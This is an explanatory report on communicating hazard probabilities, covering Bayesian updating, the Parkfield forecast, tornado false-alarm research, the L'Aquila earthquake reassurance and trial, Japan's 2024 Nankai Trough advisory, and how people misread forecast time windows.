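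A reliable forecast can still have little use. The temperature fell below freezing on 30% of the nights in LeClerc's task, so a forecaster who said "30%" every evening would have been perfectly reliable. A manager who relied on this forecaster would have salted every night and spent $60,000. The forecasts that varied from night to night reduced the bill to $55,000, and perfect foresight would have reduced it to $18,000. Skill is the improvement over a stated reference. Measured in money, the varying forecasts saved $5,000 of the $42,000 that perfect foresight would have saved, or about 12%.

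A single outcome can still be informative, but an event is usually far more informative than its absence. Suppose one seismologist gives a 5% chance of a damaging earthquake next week, another gives 0.1%, and a mayor finds them equally credible. The mayor should update using the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasts gave to what happened. If the week is quiet, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.999, which multiplies the odds in favour of the first seismologist by about 0.95, so the mayor's confidence in that seismologist should fall from 50% to just under 49%. If the earthquake happens, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.001, which multiplies the odds by 50, so the mayor's confidence should rise to 98%.

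If the two seismologists repeated these forecasts every week, it would take about 78 quiet weeks in a row to cancel the evidence from one earthquake. Anyone who mocks the higher forecast after one quiet week is treating very weak evidence as a refutation.

The same calculation applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by the end of 2050 and the general public gave 35%. If both groups assumed a constant rate, a year without such an event would multiply the odds favouring the experts' figure over the public's by about 0.98, which is too small a change to settle which group is right.

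Forecasts close to zero or one can fail much faster, as the 95% forecast for Parkfield did when its window closed in January 1993 without an earthquake. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* calls it "sort of, but not exactly, a failure". This is fair, because a reliable forecaster who makes twenty 95% forecasts should expect one to be wrong. Still, the absence of an earthquake was about 15 times as likely under a constant earthquake rate as under the USGS model, so even someone who had thought the USGS model nine times as likely as a constant rate should then have favoured the constant rate by about 1.7 to 1.

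The known earthquakes at Parkfield had come at intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. LibreTexts describes a 22-year schedule in which the 1934 earthquake struck ten years early and the next one, in 1966, came back on time. The schedule looks very regular if 1934 is treated as an exception. If it isn't, the intervals average about 22 years, with a standard deviation of about 7. A bell curve with these values would have put the chance of an earthquake between 1987 and 1993 at a little over half, given that none had struck before 1987. The forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, and its failure showed that it had been more confident than five intervals could justify.

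### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

USGS also set up a system at Parkfield to alert civil authorities before the earthquake. According to LibreTexts, a false alarm in this remote village would have less social impact than one in San Francisco or Los Angeles. Officials elsewhere worry about the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms stop responding. Even a small effect would matter for rare events. If each false alarm made just 0.5% of the people still listening stop for good, only 37% of the original audience would respond after 199 false alarms.

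For a long time, field research gave little support to this fear. LeClerc cites an analysis that found most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. Trainor and colleagues found that much of the hazards literature, including studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods, reported no cry-wolf effect.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter challenged this view in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used differences in false-alarm ratios across the United States to test whether tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An earlier version, *The societal impact of the tornado warning process* (2008), covered tornadoes from 1986 to 2005. Lim and colleagues report that the 2009 study found more deaths and injuries in areas with higher ratios, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's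 intensity and the length of advance warning. Trainor and colleagues put the increase at 29% to 40%, but do not say how much higher the ratio was.

This result gave forecasters a reason to issue fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reported that US tornado forecasters had raised their warning threshold while their skill stayed the same, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change because of the link between false alarms and deaths. However, casualty figures cannot show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

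Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a month after each of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The published coefficients imply that when a county's ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, were about 39% lower.

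The same interviews make this result hard to explain. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings were false alarms. After the study controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' estimates of it, and those estimates did not predict whether they acted. Residents might have responded to false alarms without being able to recall how common they were. Differences between the counties might also explain the result. The study covered only 17 counties, and its listed controls do not include the severity of the event, which ranged from a warning with no tornado to a violent tornado. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and the respondents were disproportionately female, white and over 65.

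Lim and colleagues reached a different conclusion from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. On average, 87% to 88% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties over five years had been false alarms, but respondents guessed about 39%. The actual ratio did not predict whether they had taken protective action. The odds that a person had acted were about 0.8% higher for each additional percentage point in the ratio they perceived. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess them. Respondents also reported feeling more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but no more anger.

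Differences in method could account for much of the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent warning, while Lim and colleagues relied on older memories and on what people expected to do in future. The counties in the later study averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, so a single tornado could change a county's ratio considerably. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A county's ratio only roughly reflects what any one person experienced, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The small positive link with perceived false alarms may exist only because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found the opposite: people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

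Researchers can vary false alarms in a laboratory while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc divided 388 students into nine groups for the 60-night salting task and analysed the results of 354 of them. Eight groups each received advice at one of the four thresholds in the table above, and four of them also saw the probability of freezing. The ninth group saw only a temperature forecast. LeClerc and Joslyn later published the research as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015).

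LeClerc found a limited cry-wolf effect. The students whose advice had the most false alarms trusted it least and made the worst decisions of those who received advice. But among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. At 40%, compliance fell again, perhaps because the advice now missed so many freezes. Some of the students who ignored the 10% advice may also have been right to do so, because on 11 nights it recommended salting when the chance of freezing was below 20%, too low to justify the cost.

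The experiment covered false-alarm ratios only between 53% and 68%, and its participants were students playing for a few dollars, so it cannot show how a town would respond after 199 false earthquake alarms out of 200. It does suggest that officials would do better to give the probability along with their advice than to suppress alarms. At the 20% threshold, showing students the probability with the advice saved them an average of about $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice. It also raised their trust from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, although that increase was only marginally significant.

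A probability shown without advice can discourage people from acting when they should. In an earlier version of the task, salting was worth its cost when the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. Advice alone did not help much, and students stopped following it after an average of only three nights. Students who received both the probability and the advice made fewer mistakes overall than those who saw only a temperature, and took fewer unwarranted risks at these low probabilities.

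## What happened when officials had to explain a raised but small probability?

In Italy in 2009 and Japan in 2024, officials had to explain that the chance of a large earthquake in the coming days was well above normal but still very low. A senior Italian official said on television that there was no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. The Japanese government issued a public advisory, and no great earthquake occurred during the week it covered.

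### L'Aquila before the earthquake

L'Aquila is a medieval city in the Apennines of central Italy. Earthquakes largely destroyed it in 1461 and 1703, and the national hazard map of 2004 ranked the area among the most dangerous in the country. Officials also knew that many of the city's buildings were weak. Prosecutors later used a 1999 survey of vulnerable public buildings, compiled by the volcanologist Franco Barberi, to argue that more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila had a medium to high risk of collapse, as Hall reported in *At Fault?* (2011).

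A swarm, or cluster of small earthquakes, began near the city in October 2008 and intensified in the new year. Prosecutors counted 69 tremors in January, 78 in February and 100 in March. Most swarms die out without a large earthquake. Hall cites a 1988 study of three other Italian areas, which found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks in a swarm were followed by a major earthquake within several days.

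Thomas Jordan, who chaired ICEF, gave a lower figure in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013). He estimated that the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake perhaps as much as 100-fold, but that a false alarm was still more than 100 times as likely as a failure to predict, which puts the probability below 1%. EARTH Magazine's *Judged unfairly in L'Aquila* cites published estimates of 2% to 5% for a larger, damaging shock after a swarm or during an aftershock sequence. The estimates may differ because they cover different magnitudes and periods. Any of them would have supported telling the public that a large earthquake was much more likely than usual but would probably not happen.

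Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory near the city, made a more definite prediction. He had built four radon detectors and believed that radon emissions changed in the day before an earthquake. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) reports that on 29 March Giuliani told the authorities a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably near Sulmona, some 70 kilometres from L'Aquila. The warning leaked and frightened people. The earthquake struck L'Aquila just after his week had ended. If officials had acted on his prediction, they might have evacuated the wrong town and ended the evacuation a few hours before the earthquake.

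On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office issued a press release saying that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national civil protection department, telephoned the regional councillor responsible, Daniela Stati, and a wiretap recorded the call. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2018) translates it at length. Bertolaso told Stati that her staff must never write that further earthquakes would not happen. He then said he was sending the country's best experts to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people", and scripted a similar assurance for them to give: a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so the big one would never come.

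The energy argument fails because small tremors release too little energy. Each step in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. L'Aquila had recorded about 250 tremors since January, most of them far weaker than magnitude 4. Earthquakes also cluster, so the swarm was a reason to raise the probability of a large one, if only slightly.

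### What the experts concluded and what the public heard

The Major Risks Commission, which advises the civil protection department, met in L'Aquila for one hour on the evening of 31 March. *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) identifies three main conclusions in the minutes: nobody can predict earthquakes deterministically, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term.

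Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection department and a hydraulic engineer by training, gave a television interview before the meeting started. He, Stati, Barberi and the mayor held a press conference afterwards, but according to Imperiale and Vanclay, local and national media broadcast the earlier interview instead.

| Subject | Experts at the meeting | De Bernardinis on television |
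|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large earthquake soon | Unlikely, though Enzo Boschi, a geophysicist, said nobody could totally exclude it | "No danger" |
| Meaning of the swarm | It predicts nothing, but is a reminder that a big earthquake will come sooner or later | "Favourable", because the ground was discharging energy |
| What to do | Strengthen buildings and plan better; little or no advice for residents | Agreed with a journalist that people should have a glass of wine |

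Two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy. According to the prosecutor, the claim does not appear in the official minutes.

The experts' own wording was open to criticism. Jordan quotes them as concluding that there was no reason to call a sequence of small earthquakes a "sure predictor" of a strong one. Alexander quotes minutes published by an Italian magazine, in which Barberi says there is no reason to consider such a sequence a precursor at all, and the Italian text contains no word for "sure". The quotations may differ because there were both draft and formal minutes. The wording Jordan quotes is correct, and his only complaint is that few seismologists would consider it complete. The wording Alexander quotes is much closer to saying that the swarm was irrelevant. Neither version includes the most useful fact for residents,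 that the danger was higher than in an ordinary week.

The commission did not issue its usual formal statement, and Boschi said nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake. For those six days, the public had only the interviews and the press conference.

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. Many older residents followed local custom and spent the night outdoors. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon whose father used to take the family to a nearby piazza after every tremor, remembered hearing that each shock made a large earthquake less likely. He persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay in their apartment. At 3:32 a.m. the magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought the building down and killed them both. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, told prosecutors that his family had also discussed the official reassurances and stayed inside instead of leaving the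 house as they usually did. His wife and two daughters died.

The authorities wanted to rebut Giuliani, and they could truthfully say that his method had no scientific support and that nobody could predict an earthquake. But frightened residents were asking whether an earthquake was coming, and saying that Giuliani was wrong sounded like a "no". If earthquakes are unpredictable, nobody can promise that none will come either. Jordan thinks that officials let themselves be "snookered" into answering yes or no, and that the public took their reassurance as an "anti-alarm", a forecast that no earthquake was coming. Officials could have rejected Giuliani's prediction and, in the same statement, given the raised probability and advised people which buildings to avoid.

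### The trial and its outcome

In June 2010, prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists from the meeting with manslaughter and causing bodily harm. The charges covered 29 of the deaths, according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. The case also rested on *cooperazione colposa*, or negligent cooperation, which does not require a plan to harm anyone. Some English accounts translate it as "conspiracy".

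More than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter to Italy's president that treated the case as a prosecution for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, told Hall that he was "not crazy" and knew the defendants could not predict earthquakes. He argued that Italian law required them, as public officials, to assess the risk to L'Aquila, including its crowded old buildings, and to inform people properly, and that they had instead given "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". Alexander, who knew all seven defendants personally, agrees that the court tried them as public officials, and says much of the international protest relied on second-hand accounts.

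The scientists had a serious defence. Their statements about the hazard were broadly correct, and some of them had warned for years about the danger in the region. Boschi said that nobody had invited him to the press conference and that he learned of it only after returning to Rome. De Bernardinis made his most damaging remarks before the meeting, so they could not have been a report of its conclusions, although his lawyer maintained that he had only passed on what scientists had told him. *The l’Aquila trial*, by Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues, also argues that the reassurance did not originate with the experts, and that the trial judge misused scientific data to suggest that the earthquake could have been predicted from them. If so, the scientists' protest was less mistaken about the judgment than about the charges.

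Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven on 22 October 2012 and sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he described their participation in Bertolaso's "media operation" as "conscious and uncritical" in his 943 pages of reasoning. He held that the scientists knew the meeting had a public purpose and should have corrected any misleading statements. He also faulted them for ignoring the condition of the buildings.

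On 10 November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It found no proof that they had known about the plan to make public statements, and no regulation that defined a proper risk assessment. It held that only the civil protection department was responsible for informing the public. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reported that he was found guilty in 13 of the deaths but not in the other 16. A public prosecutor complained that the ruling "puts all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection".

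Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed this outcome on 20 November 2015. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the prosecutor before that court had herself argued for it, saying that the commission's message had not been reassuring enough to overcome residents' alarm, but that the interview had been. The news agency AGI (2016) reported that in Bertolaso's separate trial, the prosecution asked for three years, but the judge acquitted him on 30 September 2016. In a later civil case over the deaths of seven students, an appeal court cleared the prime minister's office of responsibility. Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reports that the court described the students' decision to stay indoors as "incautious conduct".

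The acquittals settled criminal liability, but they do not show that the advice was good. Imperiale and Vanclay argue that the scientists escaped conviction partly because Italian law prescribed no method for assessing disaster risk. They also report that two of the scientists phoned Bertolaso that evening and told him the meeting had gone "as instructed", which is hard to reconcile with independent advice. Lucy Jones of USGS thought the appeal verdict was appropriate, but told Physics World that scientists still had to take responsibility for how others communicate their information.

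Italian officials also had a reason to fear raising the alarm. In 1985, the head of civil protection ordered people out of several villages in Tuscany after an earthquake swarm. No large earthquake followed, and investigators examined whether he had caused public panic. An official who remembered that case in 2009 could reasonably have thought that reassurance was safer for his career.

### ICEF's remedies

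ICEF recommended changes that would have given the officials in L'Aquila something better to say. An independent panel of experts would evaluate forecasting methods and interpret their results for the civil protection department. The department would set probability thresholds for action in advance, using the kind of comparison of costs and losses described above, and would publish short-term probabilities regularly, in quiet times as well as during a crisis.

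Regular publication gives people a baseline. Residents who had seen a weekly probability of 0.01% throughout 2008 would have known that a rise to 1% was exceptional, and also that most weeks at 1% pass without a large earthquake. Someone who first sees an earthquake probability during a swarm lacks that experience. Jordan therefore advises agencies not to introduce new types of information during a crisis. He also warns that if they publish nothing, people will get their information from amateurs.

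Thresholds set in advance protect officials as well as residents. An official who follows a published rule is less open to accusations of causing panic if nothing happens, or of playing down the danger if something does. The rule also makes it harder for officials to decide that the public needs calming and then look for scientists who agree.

Jordan thinks one of the main lessons of L'Aquila is that scientific advisers should estimate the probability and elected or appointed officials should decide what to do about it. A seismologist has no special knowledge of the consequences of closing a school or evacuating a hospital, and no mandate to weigh them against lives. A body that does both jobs may also shade its estimate to suit a decision it has already made. If the jobs are separate, people can tell afterwards whether the estimate or the decision was wrong.

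The main objection is that the public may hear only one account. De Bernardinis told viewers that the scientific community was assuring him, and they had no way to know that some of its members disagreed. The roles also overlapped in practice. One of the six scientists ran the civil protection department's seismic risk office, and Barberi sat beside De Bernardinis at the press conference. An expert who stays silent after a politician misquotes the advice may be keeping to the formal division of labour, but the public remains misinformed. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University who refused to sign the open letter, told Hall that people know nobody can predict earthquakes and just want clear advice on what to do.

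It would help to publish the probability under the scientists' name together with a recommended action under the officials' name. The students in LeClerc's salting experiment did best when they had both. The scientists would also need the right, and preferably the duty, to correct an official who misrepresents them. This would keep the estimate independent while still telling residents what to do tonight about a 1% chance.

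Critics have called this approach, known as operational earthquake forecasting, ineffective, distracting and dangerous, according to NIST's *Experts Defend Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. Its defenders reply that it should be used alongside other measures, such as building codes. ICEF never claimed otherwise, and Jordan concedes that nobody had yet convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term ones for civil protection.

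In *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024) review the operational earthquake forecasting systems that Italy, New Zealand and the United States now have. They also consulted 20 forecasting experts, whom they do not present as representative of the field. The experts agreed that forecasters should develop public messages together with the people who will use them, but disagreed about whether the models and tests should also depend on the user. They set no strict requirements for models, but encouraged comparison with benchmarks, testing against future earthquakes, reproducibility and transparency. According to *Better communication key to cutting earthquake death toll, experts say*, which describes research led by Deanna Sellnow, forecasters concentrated on modelling before L'Aquila and began to work with specialists in risk communication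 afterwards.

### Japan's advisory of August 2024

The Nankai Trough runs along the Pacific coast of western Japan, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Great earthquakes have struck there roughly every 90 to 150 years, most recently in 1946. The government estimates that a magnitude 9 earthquake there could kill about 298,000 people.

Japan introduced its present system in 2019, after a government report concluded that earthquake prediction was difficult. When the Japan Meteorological Agency records a strong earthquake or other unusual activity near the trough, it announces that it is investigating and convenes a panel of experts. If the panel finds that an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 has struck in the source region, the agency issues a notice whose Japanese name literally means "megathrust earthquake attention". If an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more has struck on the plate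 boundary, the agency issues its highest alert, and the government asks people who would not have time to escape a tsunami to evacuate in advance.

A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki Prefecture, at the western end of the zone, at 4:43 p.m. on 8 August 2024. About two and a half hours later, the agency issued the system's first "attention" notice. It covered 707 municipalities in 29 prefectures, according to *Rethinking the Nankai Trough Threat* (2025). The agency said a large earthquake was relatively more likely than usual, and the government asked people to carry on with daily life for the next week while checking their preparations.

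The chance of a great earthquake in that week was about 0.5%. Ohtani and Hayashi's *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* gives about 0.4%, from the government's guidelines, while a critic quoted by The Japan Times put it at 0.5% to 0.6%. The official 30-year probability at the time was 70% to 80%. Under the constant-rate formula, that is about 0.08% to 0.10% for an ordinary week, so the advisory corresponded to roughly a five- or sixfold increase. Jordan estimated a larger increase for L'Aquila, but the resulting probabilities were of the same order of magnitude.

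The notice was an advisory as this report uses the term, although English-language sources have also called it a warning and a caution, sometimes within the same text. Officials insisted that it was not a prediction, but many people wondered how seriously to take a danger that was high enough to announce but too low to interrupt their holidays.

Some local authorities closed beaches or cancelled events, while others did not, and towns differed on whether to open evacuation centres. Railways cancelled some trains and slowed others, travellers cancelled hotel bookings in the middle of the summer season, and shops ran out of bottled water. Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025) attributes some of the variation to the 2019 guidelines, which dealt mainly with the highest alert and included little about the level below it.

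The government ended its call for special caution at 5 p.m. on 15 August. In *Governor's Comments on Lifting the Special Caution Regarding “Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory”* (Koike, 2024), the governor of Tokyo then reminded residents that the chance of a Nankai Trough earthquake, or of one directly beneath the capital, was 70% within 30 years, "so it could happen at any time". The governor was right to keep people prepared, but residents who had just learned that the special danger was over might well have thought it was continuing.

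### What people understood and did

Researchers at the University of Tokyo surveyed 9,400 people online between 9 and 11 August, while the advisory was still in force. According to The Japan Times, 83% had heard of it. About 20% had checked supplies such as food and water, 9% had agreed with their families on how to get in touch, 8% had secured furniture and 2% had changed travel or leisure plans. Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the meteorological agency's assessment panel, took this as evidence that most people had stayed calm. But Ohtani and Hayashi note that in the same survey, 30% of respondents in the areas the government had designated for Nankai Trough precautions had thought a large earthquake would happen, and another 45% had expected a smaller one.

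Ohtani and Hayashi ran their own online survey from 20 to 22 August, after the week had ended. They surveyed 400 people in each of eight prefectures, repeating questions they had asked in July 2023, a year before the first advisory. Their published comparisons leave out Tokyo, most of which lies outside the designated area, so each year's figures come from 2,800 people. The table groups respondents by how likely they thought a great earthquake was within a week of such a notice.

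| Perceived probability | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 62% | 30% |
| About 10% or 25% | 27% | 33% |
| About 1% or less, but not zero | 5% | 31% |
| No earthquake | 6% | 6% |

The improvement is large, though part of the change in the third row may come from the 0.1% option added in 2024. Even so, nearly two-thirds of respondents chose 10% or more, at least 25 times the figure in the guidelines. The agency and the newspapers had repeatedly said that a great earthquake would follow only about once in several hundred such cases.

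Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that hindsight explains some of the improvement. They asked people in late August what they had thought on 8 August, when everyone already knew that no great earthquake had followed. Respondents may have remembered their earlier fears as milder than they were. If people understood the risk better because the week had been quiet, and not because of the published probability, the improvement is fragile, since they may expect nothing to happen next time.

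About a quarter of respondents said they had done nothing, and 14.5% had bought food or fuel, the sort of last-minute shopping the guidelines were meant to prevent. Only 5.5% had checked and secured their furniture, and 5.2% had moved to a safer place in the house to sleep, although the government recommended both and they cost little. Within three days, more than half no longer felt any heightened danger.

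The share of people who kept drinking water for emergencies rose from 53% the previous year to 65%, and the share who kept food rose from 42% to 52%. Ohtani and Hayashi conclude that the advisory did little for preparedness. The increases seem more than trivial, but it is hard to know how much the advisory contributed to them. A destructive earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, between the two surveys. The 2024 sample also left out people who had not heard of the advisory, and they may well have been less prepared than those who had.

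Asked what they would do next time, people were less willing than in 2023 to take most precautions at any given probability. Yet 74% wanted the government to keep issuing such notices, and only 5% wanted it to stop. More than half of those in favor made their support conditional on the government explaining the system better in normal times. Ohtani and Hayashi propose replacing "megaquake attention" with a name such as "strengthen earthquake preparations", which would describe what to do instead of suggesting a prediction. They have not yet tested whether it would work better.

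Broadcasters have also reviewed their role. *How the Media Should Prepare for Nankai Trough Earthquakes* (Yamamoto, Furusawa and Nakayama, 2025) describes how NHK's research institute conducted its own online survey about the advisory and brought media representatives together to discuss how to cover the next one.

### Critics, defenders and new guidelines

Manabu Hashimoto, formerly of Kyoto University, told The Japan Times that the probability was too low to justify the disruption and that repeated notices could make people complacent. Takeshi Sagiya of Nagoya University compared the advisory to a social experiment on the whole country. Both also worried that attention to one region makes people elsewhere feel safe. Before the 1995 earthquake that devastated Kobe, official preparations focused on the Tokai region farther east, and many people in western Japan thought a large earthquake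 was unlikely where they lived.

Katsutada Kaminuma, a retired geophysicist whose book is reviewed in *Rethinking the Nankai Trough Threat*, expects the next great earthquake between about 2045 and 2095 and considers the 2024 notice absurdly early. His objection depends on knowing that no great earthquake will happen before 2045. That is itself a prediction, and the experience at Parkfield gives little reason to trust such a schedule. His stronger argument is that no earthquake in those waters is known to have set off a great Nankai earthquake.

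The system's defenders judge it by whether people become better prepared. Shinichi Sakai of the University of Tokyo acknowledged that this is hard to measure because nobody can repeat the trial. Hirata said the government meant to nudge people to review their preparations and never told them to cancel trips or avoid the coast. By that standard, if many people cancel holidays and few secure their bookcases, the notice has produced the wrong mix of responses, even if the decision to issue it was sound.

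Even after the highest alert, usually nothing worse would happen. Hirata estimates a roughly 10% chance that a magnitude 8 earthquake in the trough would be followed by another at least as large. The government will have to explain this beforehand if it wants people to evacuate a second time.

In July 2025, the government announced plans to revise the guidelines, possibly as early as the following month. The revision would add a section for local governments and list how municipalities, companies and residents should respond to an "attention" notice, on matters such as schools, public events and evacuation sites. Towns would still adapt their measures to local conditions. For the highest alert, the government also planned to advise municipalities to designate areas below sea level for a week's evacuation. Lists like these come close to the thresholds that ICEF wanted, since each town would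 know in advance which actions should follow a notice.

On 13 January 2025, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck the same waters as the one in August. The agency again announced an investigation, but its panel decided that the event did not call for an advisory. Two days later, the government's Earthquake Research Committee raised the 30-year earthquake probability for the trough to around 80%. These decisions do not conflict, because the panel was assessing the risk over a period of days, while the committee was estimating it over three decades.

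### One fault, two 30-year probabilities

The committee put the 30-year probability at 60% to 70% in 2013 and 70% to 80% in 2018. On 26 September 2025, it replaced the single figure with two ranges, "60% to 90% or more" and "20% to 50%", as Tokyo Weekender reported.

The higher range comes from a time-predictable model, which assumes that the wait for the next earthquake depends on how much the fault slipped in the last one. A smaller slip leaves less strain to rebuild, so the wait is shorter. The model estimates past slip from how far the land rose, and the new range allows for errors in those measurements. The lower range comes from a model that uses the intervals between earthquakes instead of the uplift data, as the committee's forecasts for other regions do. Sagiya had argued the year before that the figure could fall to 30% or lower without models he considered speculative.

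At a constant rate, a 20% chance in 30 years corresponds to about 0.7% a year and a 90% chance to about 7.7%, a tenfold difference. The choice of estimate also changes how large an increase the 2024 advisory described. If the true 30-year probability was 20%, the chance in an ordinary week was about 0.014%, and 0.5% would have been a 35-fold increase instead of a five- or sixfold one.

In California, Field and colleagues handled a similar disagreement between models by weighting them and publishing an average along with the spread. The Japanese committee judged neither model scientifically superior and published both results. Publishing both was more open about the epistemic uncertainty, but it left local officials to decide what to tell people. The mayor of Shizuoka called the result "extremely confusing". The mayor of Tokoname feared that the wide range would weaken residents' interest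 in preparing, and an official from Kochi expected to focus on the higher figures.

The committee recommended the same emphasis on the higher range for the Nankai Trough, to raise awareness. Under ICEF's division of labour, judgments about how to influence behaviour belong to the officials who decide on precautions. A committee that prefers a number for its effect also gives sceptics a reason to discount the next one. The emphasis makes little difference to a family deciding whether to bolt a bookcase to the wall, which is worth doing at either 20% or 90%. It could matter a great deal to a ministry dividing money between regions, because the ministry would be comparing the higher range for the Nankai Trough with figures for other faults from the model that gives lower results.

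## How do people read probabilities, time windows and statements of uncertainty?

In a survey in Japan after the 2024 advisory, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they had estimated the chance of a great earthquake that week at 10% or more, when it was about 0.5%. Unlike a survey of this kind, an experiment can show which part of a message people misread, because researchers can change one phrase or map and leave everything else the same.

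### Time windows

From November 2007 to March 2008, New Zealand rehearsed its response to an imaginary volcanic eruption in Auckland. One of the scientists' bulletins gave a 25–50% chance of an eruption within 24 hours, rising to 75–90% within 48 hours. Conversations afterwards showed that one person could take a 50% chance as low while another thought it called for immediate action. The bulletins also used "in the next few days" and "within the next few days" interchangeably.

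Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, tested both problems in an online survey of 179 people, 92 of them scientists. Most of the rest came from groups such as civil defence, the emergency services and infrastructure companies. One question gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption in the next ten years. Respondents rated how likely an eruption was in years 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15, on a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain". Half read "in the next 10 years" and half read "within the next 10 years".

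Among those who read "in", 23 rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, 6 rated year 1 as more likely, and 45 rated them equally. Among those who read "within", the numbers were 16, 8 and 48. Only the "in" group showed a statistically significant skew, and Doyle and colleagues suggested that "within" might correct it. But they reported no direct test of the difference between the groups, and the two splits are not very different.

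If eruptions occur at a constant rate, one is equally likely in every year. The *first* eruption is roughly three to seven times as likely to come in year 1 as in year 10, so the higher ratings for year 10 skew in the wrong direction. Some respondents may have read "year 10" as "by year 10", which would justify a higher rating. But they should then have rated year 15 higher still, and both groups rated it lower than year 10 on average.

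The ratings for year 1 suggest that many participants made a bigger mistake and applied the ten-year probability to a single year. By the constant-rate formula, a 68–88% chance over ten years is only about 11–19% in any one year. Yet 58% of the "in" group and 65% of the "within" group rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. Another possible explanation is that the scenario led them to expect an early eruption. A reader who applied the Los Angeles forecast to a single year would think a large earthquake had a 60% chance of striking this year.

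Doyle, McClure and colleagues reported in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* (2014) that people also judge an eruption more likely towards the end of a time window when the window is shorter than a week. Wording the forecast with "within" did not reduce this skew, and scientists did not differ significantly from non-scientists. The skew matters more in an emergency, because a resident who underestimates today's risk from a one-week forecast may put off leaving.

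The same thing happens with earthquakes. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, showed expert forecasts to 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch. Participants judged a Wellington earthquake more likely towards the end of a 50-year window. For a large aftershock in Christchurch, their estimates rose at first and then levelled off, although aftershocks generally become less frequent with time. Participants' ratings of how likely they were to prepare stayed constant across both windows, so it is not clear that people who expect an earthquake late will prepare late. However, what people say about preparing may not match what they do.

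In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) added a time statement to anchor readers at the near end of the window. According to the NZ Herald, they surveyed around 200 people who were in the south Wellington area during the earthquakes. The statement reduced the skew for an aftershock forecast running from 24 hours to one week, but did not remove it for a forecast running from seven days to one year, which is closer to the length of a long-term forecast.

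USGS's aftershock forecasts include a probability for the next day. A long-term forecast could similarly put "about 3% in any one year" beside "60% in 30 years". That would correct the mistake of applying the full 60% to a single year, whether or not it changed when people expected the earthquake.

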